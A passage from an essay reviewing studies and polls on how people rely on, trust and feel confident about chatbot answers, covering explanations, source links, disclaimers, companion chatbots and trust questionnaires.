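| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

The confidence ratings are for people's own final answers. Explanations raised both confidence and agreement, whether Theta was right or wrong. That made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. (They agreed more often with its bare wrong answers than with its bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

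Explanations look worse in this experiment than they would with a more accurate chatbot. If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, adding an explanation would raise their accuracy from about 65% to 75%, while adding links alone would raise it to about 71%. Explanations would still make its errors harder to catch.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links cut agreement with it from 78.2% to 68.2% but raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some people had good reason to be more confident because they had opened a link and found the right answer, but people opened a link for only about 28% of these answers. If only those who opened one had become more confident, they would have needed an average rise of about 1.8 points, to nearly the maximum. Links therefore probably also reassured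 people who didn't open them, and some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer seem more credible.

Some explanations contradicted the answers they accompanied. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, and those three questions may have been easier in other ways.

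Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then had them try again with follow-up prompts. On the second attempt, people were surer of their answer in 19 of 47 cases and less sure in 8, but they changed it in only 3. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. The sample is tiny, but based on the research on repetition, we would expect a nervous user who keeps asking to become surer in the same way.

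### Credit for the chatbot's work

Using a chatbot may also change how sure people are of themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat with advice that GPT-4 had written in advance. Before and after each task, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information.

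In the first study, 200 people in the United States could choose whether to see the advice. They asked for it on 81% of the events, more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves. Those who declined it gained more self-confidence from the task than those who asked. But people who turn down help may differ from those who want it, so in a second study, a random half of the 300 participants received advice on two of the four events.

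In Colombatto and colleagues' second study, people's average self-confidence after planning was the same with advice as without it, although the paper reports that advice boosted it. With advice, self-confidence afterwards depended less on how self-confident people had been beforehand, which suggests that advice made people who began unsure feel surer and people who began sure feel slightly less so. This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042) and may not hold in another sample, whereas confidence in the AI rose more clearly.

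Some extra self-confidence might also have been reasonable. The researchers asked people how confident they were "in planning this event", which someone could easily take as a question about the finished plan. Plans made with advice were more complete, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer against 43.5% without it. However, the researchers had removed three important steps from each piece of advice, and people who saw the advice included fewer of these than people who didn't (17.9% against 24.7%), so they may have left out some steps they would have thought of on their own.

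Other experiments more directly suggest that people credit themselves with a machine's work. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies in which people rated their own knowledge more highly after searching the internet, and one in which people who solved logic problems with AI help became overconfident about their performance.

In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) of the company ddai Inc. define the fallacy as taking work done with a language model's help as evidence of one's own independent ability. For example, someone might get a chatbot to write a working program and conclude that he can program. This differs from overreliance because the program may be perfectly good. They suggest people make this mistake because the output resembles skilled human work, the model's process is hidden, the user does less of the thinking, and the back-and-forth makes it unclear who contributed what.

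This is a hypothesis, and the paper says that its examples are not controlled tests. The planning experiment is mild evidence against it. Everyone planned the last event alone, and people who had received advice on the earlier events were no more confident beforehand than people who had not. But they had received advice only twice, on different kinds of event, and it appeared in a panel beside their own writing, so they could easily see which work was the AI's. A fairer test would have people build something with a chatbot over many exchanges, predict how well they could do a similar task alone, and then do it.

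## Cases in which reliance, trust and confidence come apart

In the experiment with hedged medical answers, people who felt less sure of the AI's answers also followed them less often. Trust can also accompany reliance and confidence. Jake Moffatt believed the answer Air Canada's chatbot gave about refunds, relied on it when he bought tickets, and held the airline responsible when the answer turned out to be wrong. But people can have one or two of the three without the others, as in the last four rows of this table.

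| Case | Relies on the answer? | Holds someone responsible? | Feels sure of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An airline customer books a flight on a chatbot's word | Yes | Yes, the airline | Yes |
| A student stuck at 2 a.m. uses an explanation she doubts | Yes | No | No |
| A solicitor finds a summary convincing but reads the judgment | No | No | Yes |
| A cook asks how long to boil an egg | Yes | No | Yes |
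| A lonely user confides in a companion chatbot | For company, not for facts | Perhaps | The question hardly arises |

The table has no row for trust without reliance, because trust in the narrow sense is a kind of reliance. In Lee and See's wider sense, people can trust a source they never use. Some students, for example, trust their teaching assistants but never consult them.

### Students who use answers they doubt

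Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of short explanations from electrical engineering, one from a human source and one written by an AI system. Some explanations were deliberately wrong. The researchers left the first pairs unlabeled, then labeled each explanation in later pairs with its source, and in one round they swapped the labels. Students chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence from 0 to 10 and talked through their reasons.

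The students thought teaching assistants knew the subject and where students struggle, but said they avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a bother. They said that AI makes things up and reasons shallowly, but they used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," said one student, who also called it terrible at maths.

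Pal and colleagues describe this as low trust with high reliance. Their formal definition of trust includes benevolence and integrity, but the students' reasons were nearly all about competence. "Trust" here therefore means something close to perceived reliability, and the students relied most on the source they thought less reliable.

Eight people are enough to show that this combination occurs, but too few to show how common it is. They studied computer science, so they probably knew more than most users about how models go wrong. They also reported their own use of AI, which no one recorded.

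Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently, with judgements of competence driving trust and social convenience driving reliance. Their interviews can be explained without assuming this. Suppose a wrong explanation would waste an hour of a student's time, and she thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time and the teaching assistant 95%. On average, she would lose 12 minutes by using the chatbot and 3 by asking the assistant. But if she would give up half an hour to avoid the embarrassment of asking, then asking the assistant is equivalent to losing 33 minutes. She uses the chatbot, although she thinks it is four times as likely to be wrong. If she came to think it was right only 40% of the time, she would expect to lose 36 minutes by using it and would go to the assistant instead. Her reliance on the chatbot therefore depends on how reliable she thinks it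 is, as well as on how much she wants to avoid embarrassment.

### More use, little trust

American adults seem to share the students' attitude. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 of them in March 2026 and found that 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, a share that had hardly changed. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called the contradiction "striking".

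To some extent, the people who use AI and the people who doubt it are different people. NORC, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,090 adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). About 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other. That may be so, but NORC asked about trust only once, and people who expected AI to be accurate may have been more likely to start using it.

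Even so, many people must both use AI and doubt it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of adults had used AI for research and only 21% gave one of the two trusting answers, so at least 30% had used it for research without giving a trusting answer. Excluding everyone who had no opinion on trust lowers that minimum to about a quarter of adults. NORC's figures are similar. Combining the share of adults at each level of personal use with the share at that level who had little or no trust in AI suggests that about a fifth of all adults, or a third of users, used AI without trusting it much.

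The size of the gap depends on how pollsters word the question and group the answers. Quinnipiac asked how much of the time people could trust the information, and 49% chose "only some of the time". NORC asked how much they trusted it, and 45% chose "some trust". These answers could easily reflect the same middling opinion. But Quinnipiac groups the middle answer with "hardly ever", so 76% of Americans appear to have little trust in AI, while NORC groups it with "a lot", so half of them appear to trust it.

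Both questions are about information, so they come closest to measuring perceived reliability. The measure is rough because "information generated by AI" covers more than chatbot answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 28% had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated, and someone fooled this way might answer "hardly ever" but still think quite well of a chatbot's recipes. The answers also don't show whether people believed the last reply they read, or what they did in response.

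Other polls measure scepticism about AI's effect on society and the companies developing it, which people can hold while still thinking that chatbots give good answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question in between. More people expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years (40%) than good (16%), and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Yet 28% of adults said chatbots helped keep them informed, and only 5% said the opposite.

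One poll question comes close to measuring trust in the narrow sense. CNN asked how much people trusted AI companies to do what is best for their users, and 69% said a little or not at all, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). The question is about the companies' goodwill, which Baier thinks trust depends on. Someone can doubt that goodwill and still think the chatbots are accurate.

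The health polls match the students' case most closely because they include people's reasons for using chatbots. Healthcare Dive reports that in a Pew survey from April 2026, only 18% rated chatbots as extremely or very accurate on health, while nearly half called them very convenient. Two months later, Pew asked 3,488 adults why they used them. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Among these users, about four in five wanted information quickly and about two in three wanted it at little or no cost. Roughly half had asked about something they were uncomfortable talking about, which is the same fear of judgement the students had.

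Of the same users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. Helpfulness and accuracy are different measures, and the two surveys sampled different people. But a user could reasonably rate a chatbot low for accuracy and high for helpfulness, for example if it explained a lab result well enough for her to ask her doctor a better question.

### Convinced, but still checking

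The solicitor in the table asks a chatbot what a court decided about a tenant's deposit. The summary is clear and fits what she remembers, and she has no real doubt that it's right. But she doesn't rely on it. She reads the judgment before signing the letter because she will have to answer for what it says. Judges have punished lawyers who skipped this step and cited invented cases.

A person may check a chatbot's answer out of responsibility rather than doubt. Pal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's reliance on AI in legal and organisational settings varied more with pressure to account for their decisions than with how much they trusted the system. This pressure doesn't always lead to more checking. Pal and colleagues also mention that people may rely on AI because they can shift the blame onto it. For this reason, a junior employee might follow a system she doubts if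 her firm has told everyone to use it and she would have to explain any departure from its advice.

There is little direct evidence about professionals who are sure of a chatbot's answer but check it anyway. In the Quinnipiac poll, which covers the patient's side, pollsters asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

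Brian O'Neill, another computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes this as a sign of how little people trust AI. Distrust may be part of the reason, but someone who fully accepted the AI's record could still want both. A doctor who misses more tumours than the AI may still catch some that the AI misses. If the AI misses 5 tumours in 100 and the doctor misses 10 in 100, independently of each other, together they would miss only 1 in 200, though they would also raise more false alarms. A patient may also want a person who can explain the result and take responsibility for it.

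People become more reluctant to rely on AI as it takes over more of a decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants got to know three AI advisers and then considered six tasks, including apologising to someone, screening job candidates and dividing a charity donation. They would not consult any of the advisers in 12% of cases, and would not let any of them act in 38%. The tasks and advisers were the same, so a lower opinion of the advisers' general competence can't explain the difference. Participants might have wanted to check the result, or felt that an apology should be their own. The tasks were imaginary, and people may hand over more in practice when they are busy.

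### Everyday questions

Most questions people ask chatbots matter far less than a legal letter. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg believes the answer and sets a timer, without considering who would be to blame if the answer were wrong.

Many people rely on a chatbot for small questions even when they don't think much of it. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 18 to 30 to use My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks in 2024, and surveyed them three times. Several followed its suggestions on minor matters, and one reported making a "banger carbonara" from its recipe. Many participants wouldn't rely on it for scientific or complex information, partly because it gave no sources.

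Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, use an idea from the philosopher Martin Heidegger to describe what happens when a chatbot's answer is wrong. A carpenter who is used to her hammer attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer. If the head comes loose, she has to stop and look at the tool itself. Similarly, a user who recognises an error in a chatbot's answer stops, wonders why the chatbot produced it and perhaps starts to doubt its other answers. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815, nearly three centuries after he died.

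People react this way to a faulty tool, without resenting it or demanding an apology. So the account fits cases of reliance and confidence without trust very well, but it covers only errors that the user notices. Heersmink and colleagues point out that someone who knows nothing about the Renaissance would carry on as before, as sure of 1815 as of any other date.

It may also hold only while little is at stake. If a chatbot told the cook that a wild mushroom was safe to eat and he ended up in hospital, he would very likely look for someone to blame. He might realise that he had been counting on the developer all along, or he might start to blame the developer only because he was hurt. His earlier behaviour would be the same in both cases. None of the polls asked users whom they would blame for a bad answer, though that question would be a better guide to trust in the narrow sense than asking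 how much they trust AI.

Some people rely on AI-generated answers without knowing it. In Pew's survey of chatbot use, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Someone who can't tell an AI summary from the rest of the page is unlikely to be holding its developer responsible for it.

### When a companion changes

Users of companion chatbots can have nearly the opposite attitude to the cook's, caring a great deal about the chatbot and very little about whether it gets facts right. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, removed erotic role-play from it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, whose manner many users had grown fond of, with GPT-5. It soon restored the old model for paying customers after protests, then withdrew it again in 2026. Each time, some users said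 they felt betrayed or bereaved.

Bereavement is a response to loss and doesn't require anyone to have done wrong, whereas betrayal requires someone to have let the user down. It's hard to see how the chatbot could have done this, because the company decided to change it, often after encouraging users to become attached and charging them for the attachment. Someone who had counted on the company to look after what it sold them could fairly feel let down, and counting on the company in this way is trust in the narrow sense.

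We can't tell whom users trusted just from whom they complained to, though. A widow may be furious with a hospital because she loved her husband. Likewise, a user who trusted the chatbot as a friend and a user who merely enjoyed it would both have to complain to the company, since only the company could bring the old model back. We could learn more from what they want. A user who is content once the old model returns was mainly upset at losing it, while one who still wants an apology, or a promise of notice next time, is holding the company responsible. A user who asks why the chatbot itself turned cold on him seems to have expected loyalty from it. On the standard argument, that expectation is a mistake about what chatbots are, but it is also a sincere trusting attitude.

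Users who asked for GPT-4o back wanted the older model even though OpenAI presented the new one as more accurate. Landerberg and colleagues saw a milder form of this indifference to accuracy. Participants who used My AI like a search engine were often disappointed with it, while those who thought of it as a social chatbot tolerated more imprecision and judged it more favourably.

The number of people who feel this strongly is unclear, because those who protest in public are probably the most attached. In Pew's survey of chatbot use, 10% of American adults had used chatbots for emotional support and 4%, or about ten million people, had used them for companionship. Many Americans disapprove of the practice, and about half of those under 30 told Pew Research Center (2026) that chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness.

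None of the 27 My AI users in the study described a strong bond with it. Many greeted it and were polite to it, "almost instinct" in one woman's words, but some found its friendliness false or uncomfortable and trusted it less as a result. The same woman complained that it kept sending her adverts, and others suspected Snapchat of wanting their data. So these users treated the chatbot a little like a person, but directed their distrust at the company. The study is weaker evidence about companion chatbots, because the participants had little experience of My AI, used it for only four weeks and weren't looking for an artificial friend.

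### Talking to something like a person

People can be polite to a chatbot without trusting it, but several writers think that a chatbot's resemblance to a person encourages trust, confidence and reliance at the same time. Heersmink and colleagues describe two ways this could happen.

The first is *anthropomorphism*, or attributing human traits to something that isn't human. A chatbot calls itself "I", remembers what the user said earlier in the conversation and answers follow-up questions. ChatGPT's replies appeared word by word, as if someone were typing, and a pause before the reply could feel like thought. Users may come to experience the chatbot as what the philosopher Don Ihde calls a "quasi-other", something more than an object but less than a person or an animal. Heersmink and colleagues argue that the more users experience it this way, the more they tend to trust its answers.

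The second is conversational flow. The chat window is so simple that users soon stop noticing it, and the replies are easy to understand. A user absorbed in the exchange can lose track of time and has little reason to ask where a claim came from. The user also can't see what data the model learned from or why it gave a particular answer, which makes the reply hard to assess.

Flow and anthropomorphism seem to affect different things. Flow could make a user surer of an answer and less likely to check it, but it gives her no more reason to feel that anyone owes her the truth than being absorbed in a novel or a spreadsheet would. Anthropomorphism might lead her to expect honesty or concern, and so to feel wronged if the answer is bad. Heersmink and colleagues use "trust" for a willingness to accept a model's output as a way of gaining knowledge, which covers both effects without distinguishing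 them. Their argument also draws on the free ChatGPT and Google's Bard of 2023, which often gave no sources or made them up. Chatbots that link to their sources give users an easy way to break the flow, if they choose to follow the links.

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, describe other mental shortcuts. *Authority bias* leads users to assume a chatbot is right because it appears knowledgeable. The *halo effect* leads them to see one good quality, such as politeness or fluent writing, and assume others, such as accuracy. Gulati and Oliver therefore suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson working for whoever runs it. They also suspect that more openness about errors and training data would make people trust chatbots less.

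Comparing a chatbot to a salesperson is useful for anyone inclined to think of it as a friend, especially now that some chatbots carry advertising. But the paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and some of its support is only distantly related. For authority bias, it cites Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which an experimenter in the room told people to give someone electric shocks, a very different situation from reading a paragraph about painkillers. Two of the My AI users' complaints also count against a simple halo effect, since users noticed the sales pitch and disliked the flattery.

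Gulati and Oliver suggest that users may say more in a text chat, and accept more guidance, because there is no face in it to make them feel watched or judged. The students gave much the same reason for choosing AI over a teaching assistant. They could get the kind of answers a person would give without worrying that anyone would think less of them. If this is right, making a chatbot more humanlike could increase users' attachment to it but reduce their reliance on it for embarrassing questions.

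### Warmth, personal touches and shared values

*Personalized to Persuade* tested two of the features that supposedly build trust. The 407 UK participants read about a fictional city planning an automatic flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve this and then questioned an AI assistant, which always made the same arguments against the experts. Some got a warm version with greetings, praise and emojis, some got explanations that referred to their job, studies or hobbies, and others got both or neither.

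Neither feature detectably changed people's emotional trust in the assistant, their trust in its competence, or their decisions. Depending on the version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

People also rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, before and after. The plain, neutral assistant reduced it the most. Warmth alone and personal references alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points, but an assistant with both reduced confidence about as much as the neutral one. Style therefore affected people's confidence without detectably affecting their decisions, possibly because a 7-point shift is too small to change many yes-or-no answers.

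Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI thought less of the assistant's competence but were more likely to follow its advice, a result that resembles the student interviews on a larger scale. The paper suggests that they may have been too sure of their own ability to judge the advice, or may have used it without thinking highly of its source. Neither explanation has been tested, and people who rate themselves as familiar with AI may not understand it.

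The experiment is evidence against the idea that friendliness reliably makes people trust a chatbot, feel more confident and rely on it more. It doesn't show that warmth never matters, because the participants had nothing to lose, there was no correct answer, and they rated even the neutral assistant as slightly warm. A few minutes with a flood adviser that uses emojis is also a poor model of months with a companion chatbot.

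*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* distinguished whether an adviser's recommendation fits the user's values from whether its reasons do. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation. For someone who put kindness above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because turning up shows that you care. A second recommended it because it would be good for your reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not wearing yourself out.

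When participants chose which adviser they would ask, they most often picked the one that matched their values but argued against the favoured decision, in 40% of cases. They picked the adviser that matched both in 31% of cases and the one that matched only the decision in 29%. People seem to have liked hearing a case for the other option in terms they cared about. However, the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do. Someone who values kindness may still have wanted to stay at home, in which case the adviser that matched only her values was recommending what she already wanted.

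The preference also faded when participants considered consulting the advisers on new tasks, or letting them draft messages or act. Their choices moved towards the adviser that had matched both their decision and their reasons, though no adviser was a clear favourite. This may be because people find an adviser that argues the other side useful when they can overrule it, but a nuisance when it will act for them. The participants who felt most strongly about their values were the most likely to refuse to consult any adviser or let one draft for them, so whether an adviser shares their values may matter least to them.

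### When users question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what users typed next in ordinary conversations, whereas experiments like those above tell participants what to read and ask them what they think. They collected 489,283 exchanges, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations that people had shared or allowed researchers to use. Most of the conversations were with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, between 2023 and 2025. In about three quarters of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

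Biswas and Lin had a language model sort these replies. *Checking* meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" *Challenging* meant saying that the answer was wrong or proposing another. *Accepting* meant carrying on without doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels for checking and challenging, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

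The other 71% are harder to interpret. The student who doubts an explanation but has no alternative, the solicitor who opens the judgment in another window and the cook who sets his timer would all count as accepting. So would someone who gave up on the answer and asked about a related topic. Biswas and Lin say that their labels describe visible acts and not private trust. The figure is best read as a measure of how often users raise their doubts with the chatbot itself.

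Appeals to authority in chatbot answers, such as phrases about research or experts, were associated with slightly more checking and challenging by users, whereas authority bias alone would predict less. A word search found such phrases in 31.9% of answers, or about 21% after a rough allowance for false matches. Only 1.33% contained a written web address, although the saved records may have lost some links.

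Users also questioned answers with web addresses more often. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high after these answers as after similar answers without an address, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. The links were not assigned at random, so this does not necessarily conflict with the experiment in which source links made people more confident. Chatbots may give addresses mainly when the subject is disputed or the user has already asked for evidence, and users would question more answers in those cases anyway.

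Hedges made little difference overall. Users were about 10% more likely to check a hedged answer, relative to accepting it, and 4% more likely to challenge it. The pattern was clearer when people wanted technical help, where they checked hedged answers more and challenged them less. That seems a reasonable response to "this might be a driver problem", since the user can ask how to find out but has no definite claim to dispute.

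Questioning was also very uneven across conversations. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five checkable answers. In the 10% of these conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. A user who had questioned one answer was 25 percentage points more likely to question the next, almost entirely because some conversations had more questioning than others. Within a conversation of eight or more checkable answers, questioning one raised the chance of questioning the next by only about 3 or 4 points.

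The most sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than help with writing (5.2%). Technical errors are often easy to notice and complain about, for example when a program crashes.

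## Measuring the three and correcting each when it is misplaced

Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires because users' messages show the doubts they voice but not what they leave unsaid. People rate how much they agree with each statement in a list, and the researchers combine the ratings into a trust score. Two people can get the same score for different reasons, so when a score seems too high, it is hard to know what to correct.

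### What trust questionnaires measure

Two recent questionnaires show what goes into a score. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used eleven statements about chatbots and health, adapted from an older scale about technology for legal advice. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) wrote eight statements about language models in general and later dropped two.

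The table sorts all nineteen, in shortened form. "Felt assurance" means feeling comfortable or sure about using a system. It resembles confidence, but isn't about a particular answer.

| What the statement is about | Zhou and colleagues | De Duro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | Competent and effective; can always rely on them in a tough health situation; could count on them with a crucial health problem | Competent, precise and free of hallucinations (dropped); won't make my job harder by careless work |
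| Responsibility | Nothing directly. Nearest: honest; interested in my well-being; would use the hospital or clinic behind the technology | Nothing directly. Nearest: will respond caringly to my worries |
| Felt assurance | Comfortable acting on the information; wouldn't hesitate to use it; would confidently act on the advice | At ease and free to share ideas (dropped) |
| Something else | Would give my name, address and phone number; would share details of my health problem | Dismayed if cut off; spend plenty of time on prompts; always have the last word; trust models more than other people |

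Some of these placements are debatable, because "honest" may just mean accurate to some people, and "count on" can express a demand as well as a prediction. But suppose two users both think a chatbot is usually right and feel comfortable using it, and only one of them would demand an explanation from the developer if it harmed them. They could still give identical answers to all nineteen statements, so neither questionnaire measures trust in the narrow sense.

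Other scales have similar problems. Of the twelve that Everett and colleagues list, half cover moral qualities as well as performance. One includes "The developers are trustworthy", which comes closer to responsibility. On another, people rate whether they feel assured because a reputable institution made the system and so it must have passed credible regulation. Someone who feels assured for a different reason has no good way to answer. A three-statement scale includes both "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable". People answer its statements so similarly that the score can hardly separate assurance from perceived reliability (its internal consistency is 0.97 out of 1).

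De Duro and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2024, of whom 521 had used a language model. They divided the six statements they kept into "closeness" (dismay, caring responses and time spent on prompts) and "reliance" (careless work, the last word and trusting models more than people). "Reliance" here means the reasoned side of trust, not behaviour. After they allowed for measurement error, closeness and reliance correlated at 0.94, so the survey barely distinguished them.

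They also concluded that "experiencing misleading outputs is not a key experience of cognitive trust", because they judged the statement about hallucinations redundant. They add that trust may still depend on hallucinations, since the other statements may carry the same information. Even this cautious version seems doubtful, because their own check for redundant pairs of statements found none. The statement about hallucinations stood out because it was tied about equally to both factors, which suggests that perceived accuracy matters to closeness as well as to reliance. The statement also measured people's opinion of the models, and nobody asked participants whether they had ever noticed a model giving false information.

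The statement "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" has a different fault. People who agreed with it tended to agree with the other two reliance statements, and De Duro and colleagues suspect that they were reacting to its first half. A careful user who overrules the model whenever she disagrees could therefore score as highly reliant.

On the final scale, where the lowest possible score is 6, people who had used a language model averaged 14.6 and people who hadn't averaged 7.4. De Duro and colleagues report this as a difference in trust, but some of the gap reflects whether people use the models, because somebody who has never used one can't have spent time on prompts or feel dismay at being cut off from it.

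### Agreement and reliance

Researchers can avoid these problems by watching what people do. The simplest measure is how often someone's final answer agrees with the advice, but it also counts answers the person had chosen before seeing the advice. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 100 questions, and each gives the same final answer as a chatbot on 80. Ann had already chosen the chatbot's answer on 70 and switched to it on 10 of the other 30. Ben had already chosen it on only 40 and switched to it on 40 of the other 60. Despite having the same agreement rate as Ann, Ben followed the advice two thirds of the time when he initially disagreed with the chatbot, while Ann did so one third of the time.

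This kind of overlap can be large. In the earlier experiment with hedged medical answers, people who never saw the AI's answers still matched them more than half the time. Seeing the answers without hedges raised that rate by only about 22 percentage points.

In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis list the eight combinations that are possible when a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios leave out the four combinations in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. An older approach counts all eight, so it treats people as overrelying if they started with a wrong answer, read the same wrong answer in the advice and kept it. Ten of the 22 studies in the review took the older approach, and eight reported agreement rates.

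Raees and Papangelis say that the field often mixes measures of trust and reliance, but they don't count how many studies confuse the two. They also excluded research that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so their 22 studies would be a poor sample for such a count. Twenty of the 22 collected ratings such as trust or confidence alongside behaviour. Researchers who do this confuse trust with reliance only if they then treat the ratings as evidence of what people did.

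Leaving out cases where a person's first answer matches the chatbot's also misses some reliance. Suppose a man thinks his tax return is due on Friday, and a chatbot gives the same day, so he doesn't open the letter from the tax office as he otherwise would have. His answer didn't change, but he relied on the chatbot in Holton's sense because he left out a precaution. To catch this, researchers would have to record what people check as well as what they answer. Asking for a first answer can also change people's behaviour, since it makes them think about the question before they see any advice.

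### A remedy for each fault

If reliance, trust and confidence can occur separately, each can be misplaced on its own, and the remedies should differ. Someone who relies too much on a chatbot for tax questions needs to know how often it answers them correctly, and needs an easy way to check. Someone who trusts a party to do a job it never took on needs to know who will answer for a mistake. For someone who feels too sure, the chatbot should express more certainty when its answer is more likely to be right.

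Two experiments described earlier suggest that these remedies don't substitute for each other. Source links made people follow wrong answers less often but feel surer of their own answers. Wording matched to the model's confidence improved people's judgements of its answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies against each other. In 2024 they gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and two photographs of jars in which they had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with small bonuses for good answers. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice wrong half the time. One group saw ordinary advice, and each of the others saw one of these versions:

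- **Disclaimer:** a reminder to verify the information, because the chatbot might not know the full context.
- **Highlighting:** red or pink shading on words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** the reasoning without the answer, which participants had to work out.

The next table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

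| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

All three versions reduced switching to wrong advice. Highlighting and the implicit answer also seem to have reduced switching to right advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer reliably improved the ratio of good switches to bad ones, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks and only this one was significant. Final accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups.

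The value of each remedy depends on how good the advice is. If people behaved the same way towards a chatbot that was right in 90% of its disagreements with them, they would make the better choice about 64% of the time with ordinary advice, 70% with the disclaimer, 59% with the implicit answer and 53% with highlighting. Highlighting would do more harm than good once the chatbot was right in more than about 56% of disagreements. People might well treat a better chatbot differently, but a remedy that makes them warier of all advice is a poor fit for a system that is usually right.

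Confidence, which participants rated for each answer before and after the advice, followed a different pattern. On the logic questions, it rose more when participants had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly. Taken separately, only the highlighting version showed a significant difference. With the disclaimer, people who switched gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right, as one would hope.

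Highlighting made people less likely to accept bad advice but did not correct their misplaced confidence. This may be because the shading marked improbable words, and a word can be improbable just because a true sentence could be phrased in many ways. Highlighting was therefore not a fair test of wording that tracks accuracy. It also lowered people's ratings of how accurate the advice seemed, while the disclaimer did not detectably lower them. If the disclaimer's effect is real, it changed what people did with bad advice without making them think much worse of the source.

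In the jar task, by contrast, no version of the advice reliably improved the ratio of good reliance to bad. When the final number was missing, 43% of people ignored bad advice completely, compared with 15% of those who saw ordinary advice, but people were also much more likely to ignore good advice. The group without the final number spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as the ordinary group. Yet this was the only version in which confidence rose reliably more after good decisions than after bad ones.

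### Warning people about health answers

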